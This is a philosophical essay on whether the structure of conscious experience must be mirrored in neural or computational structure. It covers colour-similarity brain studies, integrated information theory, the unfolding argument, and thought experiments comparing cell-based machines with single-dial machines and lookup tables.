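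In the best-known colour study, published in 2009, Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger showed people eight equally light colours, spaced evenly round a ring in a standard colour space. They recorded brain activity with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity. The activity patterns formed a closed loop in the same order as the hues in V4, an area partway along the visual pathway, but not in V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex. Yet the researchers could identify the colours more accurately from V1 than from V4. Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is currently a better candidate than V1 for the basis of colour experience.

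Loggia, Feibes and colleagues (2025), in *The representation of object concepts across the brain*, found something similar in two macaques that had spent years learning to associate colours with shapes. They scanned the monkeys over 13,952 trials and compared the responses to six colours with the distances between those colours in a standard colour space. The orderings matched in V3, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, but not in V1 or the prefrontal cortex. However, the comparison didn't use the monkeys' own judgements. The match also appeared only when the researchers projected the data onto dimensions chosen to separate the colours, and not in a more standard analysis.

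Other evidence complicates the contrast between V1 and V4. Hue seems to change faster in some parts of colour space, such as near yellow, than in others, such as near green. Macyczko, Kavcar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding*, showed people gratings that varied in hue and measured the strength of the hue differences with a matching task and with electrical signals from the visual cortex. On both measures, the same step in hue had a stronger effect around yellow.

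A shared irregularity like this is less likely than a shared ring to be a coincidence. It suggests that early visual cortex has some of the structure of colour experience. But the study measured the strength of a response rather than a pattern, and it is hard to distinguish V1 from neighbouring areas using signals recorded at the scalp.

The same approach works for everyday objects. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* draws on 4.7 million similarity judgements from 12,340 people. Researchers extracted the main dimensions behind the judgements and used them to predict fMRI responses in three volunteers. But the judgements may reflect what people know about the objects as much as how the objects look, since someone might group a violin with a drum because both are instruments.

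Reporting a colour can alter how the brain represents it, which complicates studies of colour judgements. For *A neuroimaging dataset during sequential color qualia similarity judgments*, researchers scanned 35 people who compared pairs from a set of nine colours, and asked for no report on half the trials. *Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia* (2025) uses these data to separate perception from the demands of the task. In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, Bosten and Franklin (2025) discuss a study that compared children's "qualia structures" with those of adults. They attribute the apparent changes with age to noisier data from younger children, and doubt that such judgements reveal anything about what it is like to see colours.

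### When a match counts

A match between two structures means little if we are free to invent one of them. Lyre discusses a general version of this problem, which the mathematician Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928. If we know only that some relations with a certain structure hold among a set of things, we know nothing about the things except how many there are. Lyre's solution for the brain relies on relations in space and time.

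Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, look instead at which relations the rest of the brain uses. They point out that we learn about the structure of experience from reports. If the neural structure that mirrors experience had no effect on reports, we could not learn about the structure of experience from them. They conclude that this neural structure must influence behaviour in a way that preserves its order, and they turn this requirement into four criteria.

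*Sensitivity* requires that changes in the structure affect later processing. The physical layout of cells doesn't meet this requirement. V1 contains a map of the visual field, in which cells that respond to neighbouring places lie side by side, but if a surgeon could move a cell elsewhere and keep all its connections, every signal would stay the same. This is an objection to treating the layout of the parts as important. It doesn't apply to Chalmers's requirement that there be separate parts.

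*Organisation* requires the difference to be systematic, so that small changes in the structure have small effects. In the story of Paul Revere, one lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant by sea, which was an arbitrary code. If a brighter lantern had meant a larger army, similar signals would have had similar meanings. Paßler and Doerig argue that a brain's causal structure fails this test. Adding a loop that affects nothing downstream, or disabling neurons that are silent anyway, changes how the parts could affect one another but not what the person reports.

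*Exploitation* requires later processes to use the relations. Suppose the V4 pattern for orange overlaps more with the pattern for red than with the one for blue. If the next stage keeps only the strongest signal, the rest of the brain receives no information that orange is more like red than like blue. Researchers would still find the ring of hues in V4, but the brain would not be using it. Some vision scientists have proposed a readout of this kind for colour.

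*Contextualisation* requires us to consider the surrounding network. A two-dimensional pattern might represent red versus green and blue versus yellow in one network, and pleasant versus unpleasant and calm versus excited in another, depending only on its connections to other processes.

Patterns of activation can pass all four tests if they are in the right computational context. This helps the computationalist, because it fits the earlier suggestion that a state presents a colour through how the rest of the system uses it.

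The criteria pick out structures we could detect through reports, but a structure might affect experience without affecting reports. Paßler and Doerig therefore conclude only that neural structures must influence behaviour for neurophenomenal structuralism to be empirically relevant.

There also seems to be a tension in how they treat idle parts. Whether the brain treats orange as closer to red than to blue depends partly on what later stages would do with signals for red and blue. When someone sees only orange, some of the connections involved may be silent, and it isn't obvious why these should count as context if other silent connections are irrelevant.

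### Changing the rest of the space

Fleming and Shea propose experiments that bear on this question. They distinguish two views about how a quality space affects an experience. On the "instantiated relations" view, people experience relations only between things they are actually experiencing, such as a red patch and an orange patch in the same scene. On this view, a colour is like the mercury in a thermometer, which has one level now and could have had others. On the "whole-structure" view, the entire space affects what each colour is like, even if no other colour is present. A colour is like the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where you are relative to everything else on it.

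One test is to stop the neurons that encode a certain dimension from firing. If the experiences that don't depend on those neurons stayed the same, this would favour instantiated relations. Another is to change the structure of the activation space and then artificially recreate an earlier local pattern, perhaps by using light to switch on specially modified neurons. If the same local pattern now came with a different experience, this would favour the whole-structure view.

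Showing that altering the space alters experience would not be enough to establish the whole-structure view. Fleming and Shea compare the space to a sheet with a point marked on it. Cutting a piece out of a stretched rubber sheet deforms the rest and moves the point, while cutting a piece out of a paper map leaves the point where it was. The whole-structure view implies that experience would change even in the second case.

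An experiment by Song and colleagues has been described as intriguing evidence for the whole-structure view. Training that strengthened the connections between two points in the visual field also altered the perceived distance between other, untrained points. But the training may also have changed the activity patterns that the untrained points produced, as in the rubber sheet example.

The results would also help decide between theories of consciousness. Theories that locate experience in sensory areas, or require only that another process select what is already there, could be consistent with either result. Theories that require another area to represent the sensory content again in full would be hard to reconcile with the whole-structure view, because the second area would need to copy the whole space.

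The whole-structure view resembles Mendola's idea that seeing scarlet involves experiencing other colours as possibilities. Even a result supporting the whole-structure view wouldn't refute the activity thesis, because the proposed test keeps only a local pattern of activity fixed, and a different report would involve different activity elsewhere in the brain. The techniques are also currently most practical in animals, which can't describe their experiences, so Fleming and Shea suggest starting with behavioural tests of similarity.

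### Experience as a cause-effect structure

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, makes a much stronger claim than neurophenomenal structuralism. It identifies an experience with a cause-effect structure, which is roughly the complete pattern of how a system's parts, alone and in groups, constrain its previous and next states. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as "all quality is structure". Each distinction within an experience, and each relation between distinctions, has exactly one counterpart in the cause-effect structure.

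The theory starts with the structure of a single experience, whereas similarity studies compare many. Hendren and colleagues think these studies can help with qualities such as redness, which are hard to break down by introspection. But they consider a match in similarity necessary, not sufficient, for two experiences to be the same.

The experience of space shows how the theory is supposed to work. In 2019, Andrew Haun and Tononi argued that even a blank visual field feels extended because it consists of countless overlapping regions, or "spots". Every spot overlaps itself, and some spots include others. Where two spots partly overlap, their overlap is also a spot, and together they form a larger one.

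Haun and Tononi then argued that a grid of units, each connected to its neighbours, has a cause-effect structure with the same form. The causes and effects of groups of neighbouring units overlap, include one another and combine as the spots do. Parts of the visual cortex are connected in roughly this way. According to the theory, to experience extended space is to have such a structure.

According to the theory, a silent unit that could have fired still constrains what the rest of the grid can do, so someone in complete darkness can still experience an extended field. The theory also implies that strengthening the connections could change how far apart two points look, even if all the activity stayed the same. The training experiment on perceived distance fits this prediction but doesn't confirm that activity can stay the same while experience changes.

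Integrated information theory is therefore a mirroring theory, and it is about the parts of one experience, which the colour studies mostly are not. But it rejects computationalism. A conventional computer could simulate a brain neuron by neuron, but its circuits would affect one another very differently from the neurons, so the theory implies that it wouldn't have the brain's experiences. (The computational version that Chandaria and colleagues describe is an exception.)

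Hendren and colleagues argue that the theory explains more than a correlation would, because it derives its physical requirements from properties that every experience has. Yet they present the identity between experience and cause-effect structure as a conjecture. The theory shows what a detailed mirroring requirement could look like, but someone who doubts that experience needs mirroring will doubt the conjecture for the same reason.

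### The unfolding argument

In their 2019 "unfolding argument", Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog argued that experiments could never support a theory of this sort.

1. Scientists find out what a system experiences from its reports and other behaviour.
2. For any recurrent system, in which signals can return to parts they have already passed through, there is a feedforward system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs but whose signals never return.
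3. Reports therefore can't tell the two systems apart.
4. Scientists can't settle the matter by looking inside, because they don't yet know which internal differences matter to experience.
5. So if a theory implies that only the recurrent system is conscious, no experiment can support that claim. If we instead accept that the feedforward system is conscious too, the theory is false.

Integrated information theory implies that a purely feedforward system has no integrated information and therefore no experience, so the argument applies to it directly.

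The three-patch machine has three cells in a ring, so a colour can return to where it started. To unfold the machine for a run of ten bits, we build eleven rows of three cells. The first row holds the starting colours. As each bit arrives, the next row copies the previous one, unchanged for a 0 and shifted one place for a 1. The 33 cells produce the same displays as the original three for every ten-bit string, but no signal returns to an earlier cell.

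Defenders of the theory can reply that they don't need to test it on unfolded systems. Hendren and colleagues describe first testing the theory on people who can report their experiences, then applying it to unresponsive patients, animals and machines. In a reply to the unfolding argument, Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Haun appealed to the link between experience and report, which each of us knows firsthand. Someone who relies on this link can trust human reports without trusting every machine that gives the same reports.

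Herzog, Schurger and Doerig answered in 2022 that private experience can't support or refute a scientific theory, because scientists can study it only through reports. That seems to dismiss the method Hendren and colleagues describe too quickly, since scientists often extend theories to cases they can't test directly. But the evidence for the extension can be no stronger than the evidence for the theory in people. If a rival theory explained human reports equally well and counted the unfolded system as conscious, scientists couldn't use further reports to decide between them.

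The psychologist Marius Usher objected in 2021 that recurrent and feedforward networks aren't fully equivalent, because they can respond differently to changes in their structure. Suppose both versions of the three-patch machine are displaying three green patches and then receive only 1s. If the second cell of the ring gets stuck on red, it passes red on at every step, and soon the whole display is red. If the second cell in one row of the unfolded machine gets stuck on red, it passes red on only once, and a single red patch moves round the display. We can therefore use damage to find out which machine we have, but not which one has experiences, if either does.

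The unfolding argument doesn't directly undermine a computationalist mirroring requirement, because unfolding removes feedback but not components. Each row of the unfolded machine has a separate cell for each patch, and changing one cell in a row changes only one patch in that row's display. A computationalist could therefore say that both the original and the unfolded machine have enough structure for an experience of three patches.

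The same reasoning applies to the dial with eight positions and to lookup tables, as in Hoel's argument about language models. If each machine's reports depended only on its displays, no experiment based on reports could show that the three cells had a richer experience than the dial. Any computationalist who thinks the algorithm matters faces this problem, whether or not they think experience requires components.

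But this only shows that we can't use reports to test the requirement on such machines. It doesn't show that the requirement is false, or that a system's inputs and outputs determine what it experiences. The arguments for mirroring were that it allows simple laws and explains why one patch can change alone, and they still count when two theories predict the same reports.

### Shared structure and necessary structure

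Even a perfect match between the structure of colour experience and the structure of activity in V4 would show only that the two are correlated in the brains studied. Every area in those studies, including those that didn't match, contains a vast number of cells. No experiment has compared a brain with components to a brain without them.

Similarities between people's brains don't help much in settling whether a computation needs combinatorial structure to give rise to conscious experience. According to ZME Science, Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels scanned 15 volunteers as they looked at red, green or yellow rings, and could predict which colour a person was seeing by comparing that person's brain activity with other people's. Bannert cautioned that this doesn't show that one person's red looks the same as another's. We also can't learn much from the study about what other kinds of system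 would need in order to see red, because all the volunteers had human brains.

We should also expect to find some matching structure in the brain, whatever experience depends on. When people consistently judge orange to be closer to red than to blue, something in the processing behind those judgements must reflect that similarity. Where the match occurs is more informative, since it can help us choose between brain areas and between levels of description. To show that experience in general requires the structure, though, researchers would need to know whether systems without it have experiences, and such systems could give the same reports whether or not they had experiences.

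## What a computationalist can accept

The eight-position dial gives the same reports as the three cells, so a computationalist has to decide on other grounds what to say about it. The same is true of lookup tables and machines that do everything in one step. There are five consistent answers.

1. A rich experience requires components, so a machine without them doesn't have one and may have no experience at all.
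2. A machine without components has an experience, but only a simple one.
3. Components are unnecessary, so such a machine can have the full experience.
4. There are no such machines, because the supposed examples either don't compute or have components once someone builds them.
5. A rich experience requires physical parts that act on one another in the right way, and carrying out the right computation isn't enough.

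The last answer gives up computationalism, but a computationalist may end up there if the others cost too much.

### Requiring components

A computationalist who thinks experience requires components must hold that it depends on the algorithm or on how the system is organised. The cells and the dial compute the same function, so anyone who thinks the function determines experience must attribute the same experience to both.

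Chalmers can treat them differently because he bases his case for machine minds on causal organisation, not on the Turing test. He thinks two systems with different minds could behave the same way, and that lookup tables like Block's may have no minds.

This answer has two drawbacks. The more obvious is that systems with different experiences can give identical reports. Suppose a vast dial matched everything a person would say about the three patches. If we asked whether the third patch looked separate from the others, we would get a yes from both, but only the person would have an experience with separate features. In practice this needn't make us doubt each other's reports, because nobody could build such a dial. But it does mean a perfect outward match would never be enough to show that two systems have the same experience.

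The other drawback is that some level of description has to matter more than the rest. The three cells implement the machine with three components, but they also implement the machine with eight bare labels. This coarser description isn't a problem if a system has an experience whenever at least one of its computations is enough for that experience. But computationalists still have to say which computations are enough. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that even the two hemispheres of a brain probably form a simple system with two components, if we choose their states suitably, and nobody thinks those two components are enough for vision. Unless computationalists can say which components are enough, they face the dilemma about the inner workings of primitive operations again.

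### Allowing a simple experience

Perhaps the dial has eight experiences, one for each position, which have no parts but differ from one another as smells do. This view is less drastic than denying that the dial has any experience, and it still links the richness of an experience to the components of the computation.

But the case for components was about the structure of experience, and it gives no reason to think that a machine without components has any experience. If being in one of eight bare states is enough for a simple experience, being in one of two should be enough too, and then the subway turnstile has experiences. A computationalist could exclude the turnstile by adding a further condition, such as sufficiently complicated behaviour. Behaviour would then determine whether a machine had any experience, while components determined how rich it was. That view is consistent, but it's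 hard to see why the existence and richness of experience should depend on such different things.

### Granting the full experience

If a computation doesn't need components to give rise to conscious experience, computationalists can say that machines with the same responses always have the same experiences, so their reports are equally trustworthy. They could add that a lookup table and the working machine reduce to the same minimal machine.

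A computationalist who takes this view has to accept that Block's table would have Aunt Bertha's experiences. If she would have complained of a headache during the conversation, the table would have the headache. It is also unclear when the table would have it. Aunt Bertha's headache would continue while the judge was typing, but the table does nothing between remarks. So either the table's headache continues while the table does nothing, or it occurs only briefly, each time the machine looks up a reply. A table with an entry for every fraction of a second would fill the gaps, but only with more lookups.

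A computationalist can also drop the requirement for components without making experience depend on responses alone. Laws of nature could connect the states of a dial with rich experiences, as in the example of the counter, and a different law could leave lookup tables without any experience. This avoids the conclusion that a lookup table could have a headache, but it brings back the long lists and contrived rules that made components attractive as an alternative.

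### Denying that the cases arise

Some computationalists may hope that a good definition of computation will exclude the awkward machines. In *Implementing artificial consciousness*, Dung and Kersten (2024) defend a mechanistic account of computation. In the version they describe, from Gualtiero Piccinini, a system computes if its parts work together to carry out its function or purpose, it follows a rule that takes inputs to outputs, and it processes medium-independent states, which we can define without mentioning what they are made of. Digestion isn't computation on this account, because it depends on particular chemicals. Dung and Kersten think the account improves on Chalmers's, which they say counts even weather systems as computing.

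The dial meets all three conditions. Someone built it to produce displays, it follows a rule, and it could be made of brass or plastic. A lookup table in a working memory meets them too. So the mechanistic account excludes rocks but not the dial or the lookup table, which are the machines that raise the problem.

Stricter definitions don't obviously do better. The philosopher Derek Shiller imagines a huge brain whose neurons fire in apparently arbitrary patterns, and spreadsheets of rules that reinterpret those patterns so that they exactly match the activity of a human brain. The spreadsheets have no effect on the huge brain. To exclude such cases, Shiller proposes that a system's computational states must relate fairly directly to its physical parts, and that those parts must play their roles through their own causal powers and persist over time. But the dial seems to pass these tests easily,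 because it is a single lasting object whose position is its state.

Dung and Kersten also raise a dilemma for anyone who makes the conditions this demanding. If the conditions apply to all computation, they imply that ordinary laptops don't compute, which is absurd. If they apply only to the computations that matter for consciousness, they look arbitrary, because a computationalist thinks consciousness requires nothing beyond computation. Chalmers's requirement that separate components occupy separate regions avoids this dilemma. It applies to every combinatorial-state automaton, conscious or not, and under it the dial still computes but doesn't carry out the three-component computation.

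The other hope, that any table will have components once someone builds it, holds for the memory that stores three colours in three cells but not for the dial. Looking inside real devices therefore leaves fewer awkward cases but does not eliminate them.

### Moving to physical organisation

Someone unwilling to accept all of this can say that experience depends on how physical parts affect one another. Integrated information theory is the most developed view of this kind, and Campero and colleagues reproduce an example from its literature. Three networks each have three binary units and produce an output after counting eight inputs of 1. They all go through eight overall states in the same order, but their units are connected differently. According to the theory, two are unified wholes, one with a richer structure than the other, while the third is two separate systems.

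A computationalist who requires components can also distinguish these networks, because each unit's rule differs between networks. This view differs from integrated information theory when a conventional computer simulates the networks. The computationalist can say that the simulation has the right components if its stored values depend on one another in the right way, whereas on integrated information theory only the circuits running the simulation count.

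This move doesn't avoid the problems of requiring components. It still allows systems that give the same reports to differ in experience. A physical system also has parts at many levels, so the view still needs a way to choose among them. Integrated information theory has a rule for this, which is to choose the level with the most integrated information, but the rule is only as plausible as the theory.

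Most of these answers leave open whether digital computers can be conscious. Requiring components doesn't exclude them, since a program can store twenty colours separately and make each depend on its neighbour. Allowing machines without components some experience is even more permissive. Shiller's conditions would exclude conventional computers, which is why Dung and Kersten think that anyone who wants that result should give up computationalism instead. But giving up computationalism doesn't always rule out digital consciousness. Campero and colleagues distinguish objections that only challenge computationalism from those that make digital consciousness practically difficult and those that make it impossible. They put the worry that computation depends on what a system would have done in the first group, and integrated information theory in the last. The choice of level can also make a large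 difference. In illustrative assessments of current language models by Chandaria and colleagues, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how they read the evidence and how much weight they gave each level. They stress that these figures show sensitivity to assumptions and are not an established range.

### From twenty cells to one dial

The change from three cells to one dial is abrupt, but a larger example allows intermediate steps. Suppose twenty patches form a ring and follow the same rule as the three. One machine handles them with twenty two-valued cells that copy their neighbours. Another uses ten dials, each handling two patches, with four positions for the four combinations of colours. The other three machines use four dials for five patches each, two dials for ten each, and one dial for all twenty. Each dial is monadic, so it has no separate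 parts for the patches it handles. All five machines produce the same displays from the same bits.

| Number of dials or cells | Patches handled by each | Positions of each | Laws needed, with one for each position | Pairs of patches that share a dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 32 | 128 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 90 |
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 190 |

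The machine with twenty cells and the machine with ten dials each need 40 laws to connect them with experience, because 20 × 2 and 10 × 4 are both 40. The tables for each machine's own rules also have the same total length, 160 entries. Each dial needs sixteen entries, one for each combination of the bit's two values, the dial's four positions and the two colours that could arrive from the dial before it. So if we prefer components only because they allow simple laws, we have no reason to treat these two machines differently.

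We lose part of the explanation of why one patch can change alone. Patches 1 and 2 now share a dial, so neither has a component that can change while the other's stays the same. But the components still explain why patch 1 can change without affecting patch 3. At this stage, 10 of the 190 pairs of patches share a dial. That number rises to 40 and then 90, and with a single dial the components no longer explain why any patch can change without another.

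If every feature of an experience needs its own component, ten dials cannot produce an experience of twenty separate colours. A weaker requirement is that several components together determine the features by a simple rule. Ten dials easily meet it, since a list of four combinations is enough to connect each dial with its two patches. Four dials with lists of 32 combinations may meet it too. Two dials with lists of 1,024 are doubtful, and one dial fails because it is only one component. The weaker requirement therefore sets no precise point at which the experience loses its parts.

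A computationalist who requires components could say that the experience stops at some point in the series. But we can make the steps smaller by merging one pair of neighbours at a time, so that going from twenty cells to one dial takes nineteen mergers. It would be strange if an experience with twenty features disappeared completely at, for example, the twelfth merger when the eleventh had made no difference.

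It would also be strange if the colours gradually became dimmer. Every machine in the series distinguishes the same 1,048,576 displays, and sharing a dial gives us no reason to expect red to look less bright.

It makes more sense to say that the experience simplifies. With ten dials, it has ten features with four possible values each, instead of twenty with two. Each pair of patches becomes a single quality with no parts, as a flavour can seem to be. If we keep combining dials until only one is left, the experience has one quality with over a million possible values, or perhaps there is no experience at all.

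Someone who thinks components are unnecessary can say that none of these steps changes the experience. This is the simplest verdict on the series, but it doesn't explain why the experience represented by one dial position should have twenty features rather than one.

### Why fading qualia don't settle the series

Chalmers has an argument that might seem to support this simplest verdict. Suppose a silicon system could have the same organisation as a conscious person but no qualia (the felt qualities of experience). If we replaced the person's neurons with chips one by one, as in his argument about the switch, the person's experience would have to either disappear suddenly or fade.

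If experience disappeared suddenly, we could switch a whole field of it on and off by swapping a single neuron. We could even divide the swap into smaller steps, so that replacing a few molecules made the difference. Chalmers thinks this would be a sharper break than any in the other laws of nature.

If the experience faded, there would be someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe is at a basketball game and talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences a tepid pink. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. Joe is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this very implausible, so he concludes that the experience would neither fade nor disappear. He accepts that some people with brain damage insist they can see when they are blind, but replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's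 isn't.

John Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might realise he was going blind but hear himself saying that he saw a red object. Chalmers answers that Joe couldn't realise this, because everything in Joe's brain that could support a belief works just as it did before, so his beliefs can't have changed so dramatically.

A machine in the middle of our series looks rather like Joe, because it would still describe twenty separate colours even if its four dials gave rise to an experience with only four features. But Chalmers keeps the organisation fixed in his argument, whereas merging cells changes the number of components, the states each can be in and how they depend on one another. So we can't assume that the machine still makes twenty separate judgements about its experience just because it prints the same twenty words.

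Chalmers contrasts Joe with someone falling asleep, and with a dog that sees fewer colours than we do. In those cases the experience is poorer, but they also function differently. The series falls between these cases and Joe's, because the outward behaviour stays the same while the inner functioning changes.

Chalmers describes another series that looks more like ours. Tiny people replace the neurons and then take over one another's jobs until a single person does all the work. He argues that the experience would survive, and that it would belong to the whole system and not to the worker. But the worker keeps a written record of every component's state. For the twenty patches, that would mean twenty slips of paper, each giving a colour. In our series the records merge until one slip remains, with one of 1,048,576 unrelated symbols on it. Chalmers's principle is that systems with the same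 organisation have the same experiences, which doesn't settle what happens when the organisation changes.

Chalmers, however, says that we must describe a system's organisation finely enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave. A description of the twenty cells with 1,048,576 bare labels already does that, and it fits the single dial equally well. Read literally, his principle implies that all five machines have the same experience. This can't be what he intends if he thinks lookup tables may have no minds. In his earlier defence of computationalism, Chalmers asks for a level that determines "the causation of behavior", which is more suitable because the cells and the dial produce the same displays in different ways. But a computationalist who adopts this level needs a finer description than behaviour requires, and has to say how much finer.

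The series also raises a problem about replacing small parts. Chalmers says we preserve a system's organisation if we replace a sufficiently small part with another that does the same local job. The chip that replaces a neuron could work internally as a small lookup table. If that makes no difference to experience, why should it matter if we replace two neighbouring cells with a dial that sends and receives the same signals? If we keep doing this with larger and larger parts, we end up with the single dial.

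The best answer is that a part is small enough to simplify if it is smaller than the components that correspond to features of the experience. Seeing one patch presumably involves many neurons, so we can simplify the inside of one neuron and leave the component for that patch intact. Merging the components for two patches is different because it changes the components themselves. This answer is principled, but we can apply it only if we already know which components correspond to features of the experience.

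Mogensen argues in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that we can also resist Chalmers's conclusion if consciousness has vague boundaries and conscious brain activity has a certain kind of holistic structure. Vagueness might help with our series too, since it could be indefinite whether some machines have any experience. But a computationalist who thinks the experience becomes simpler has less need to appeal to vagueness, because an experience can lose features one after another while definitely remaining an experience.

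The single dial is still a difficult case for this view. Chalmers concedes that a system with no experience might reasonably make false claims about its experience, since in a sense nobody is there to be wrong. But if the dial has an experience with one simple quality, somebody is wrong when it describes twenty coloured patches. So a computationalist who requires components does better to deny the dial any experience than to grant it a simple one, unless they can explain why the dial's descriptions don't express its own judgements.
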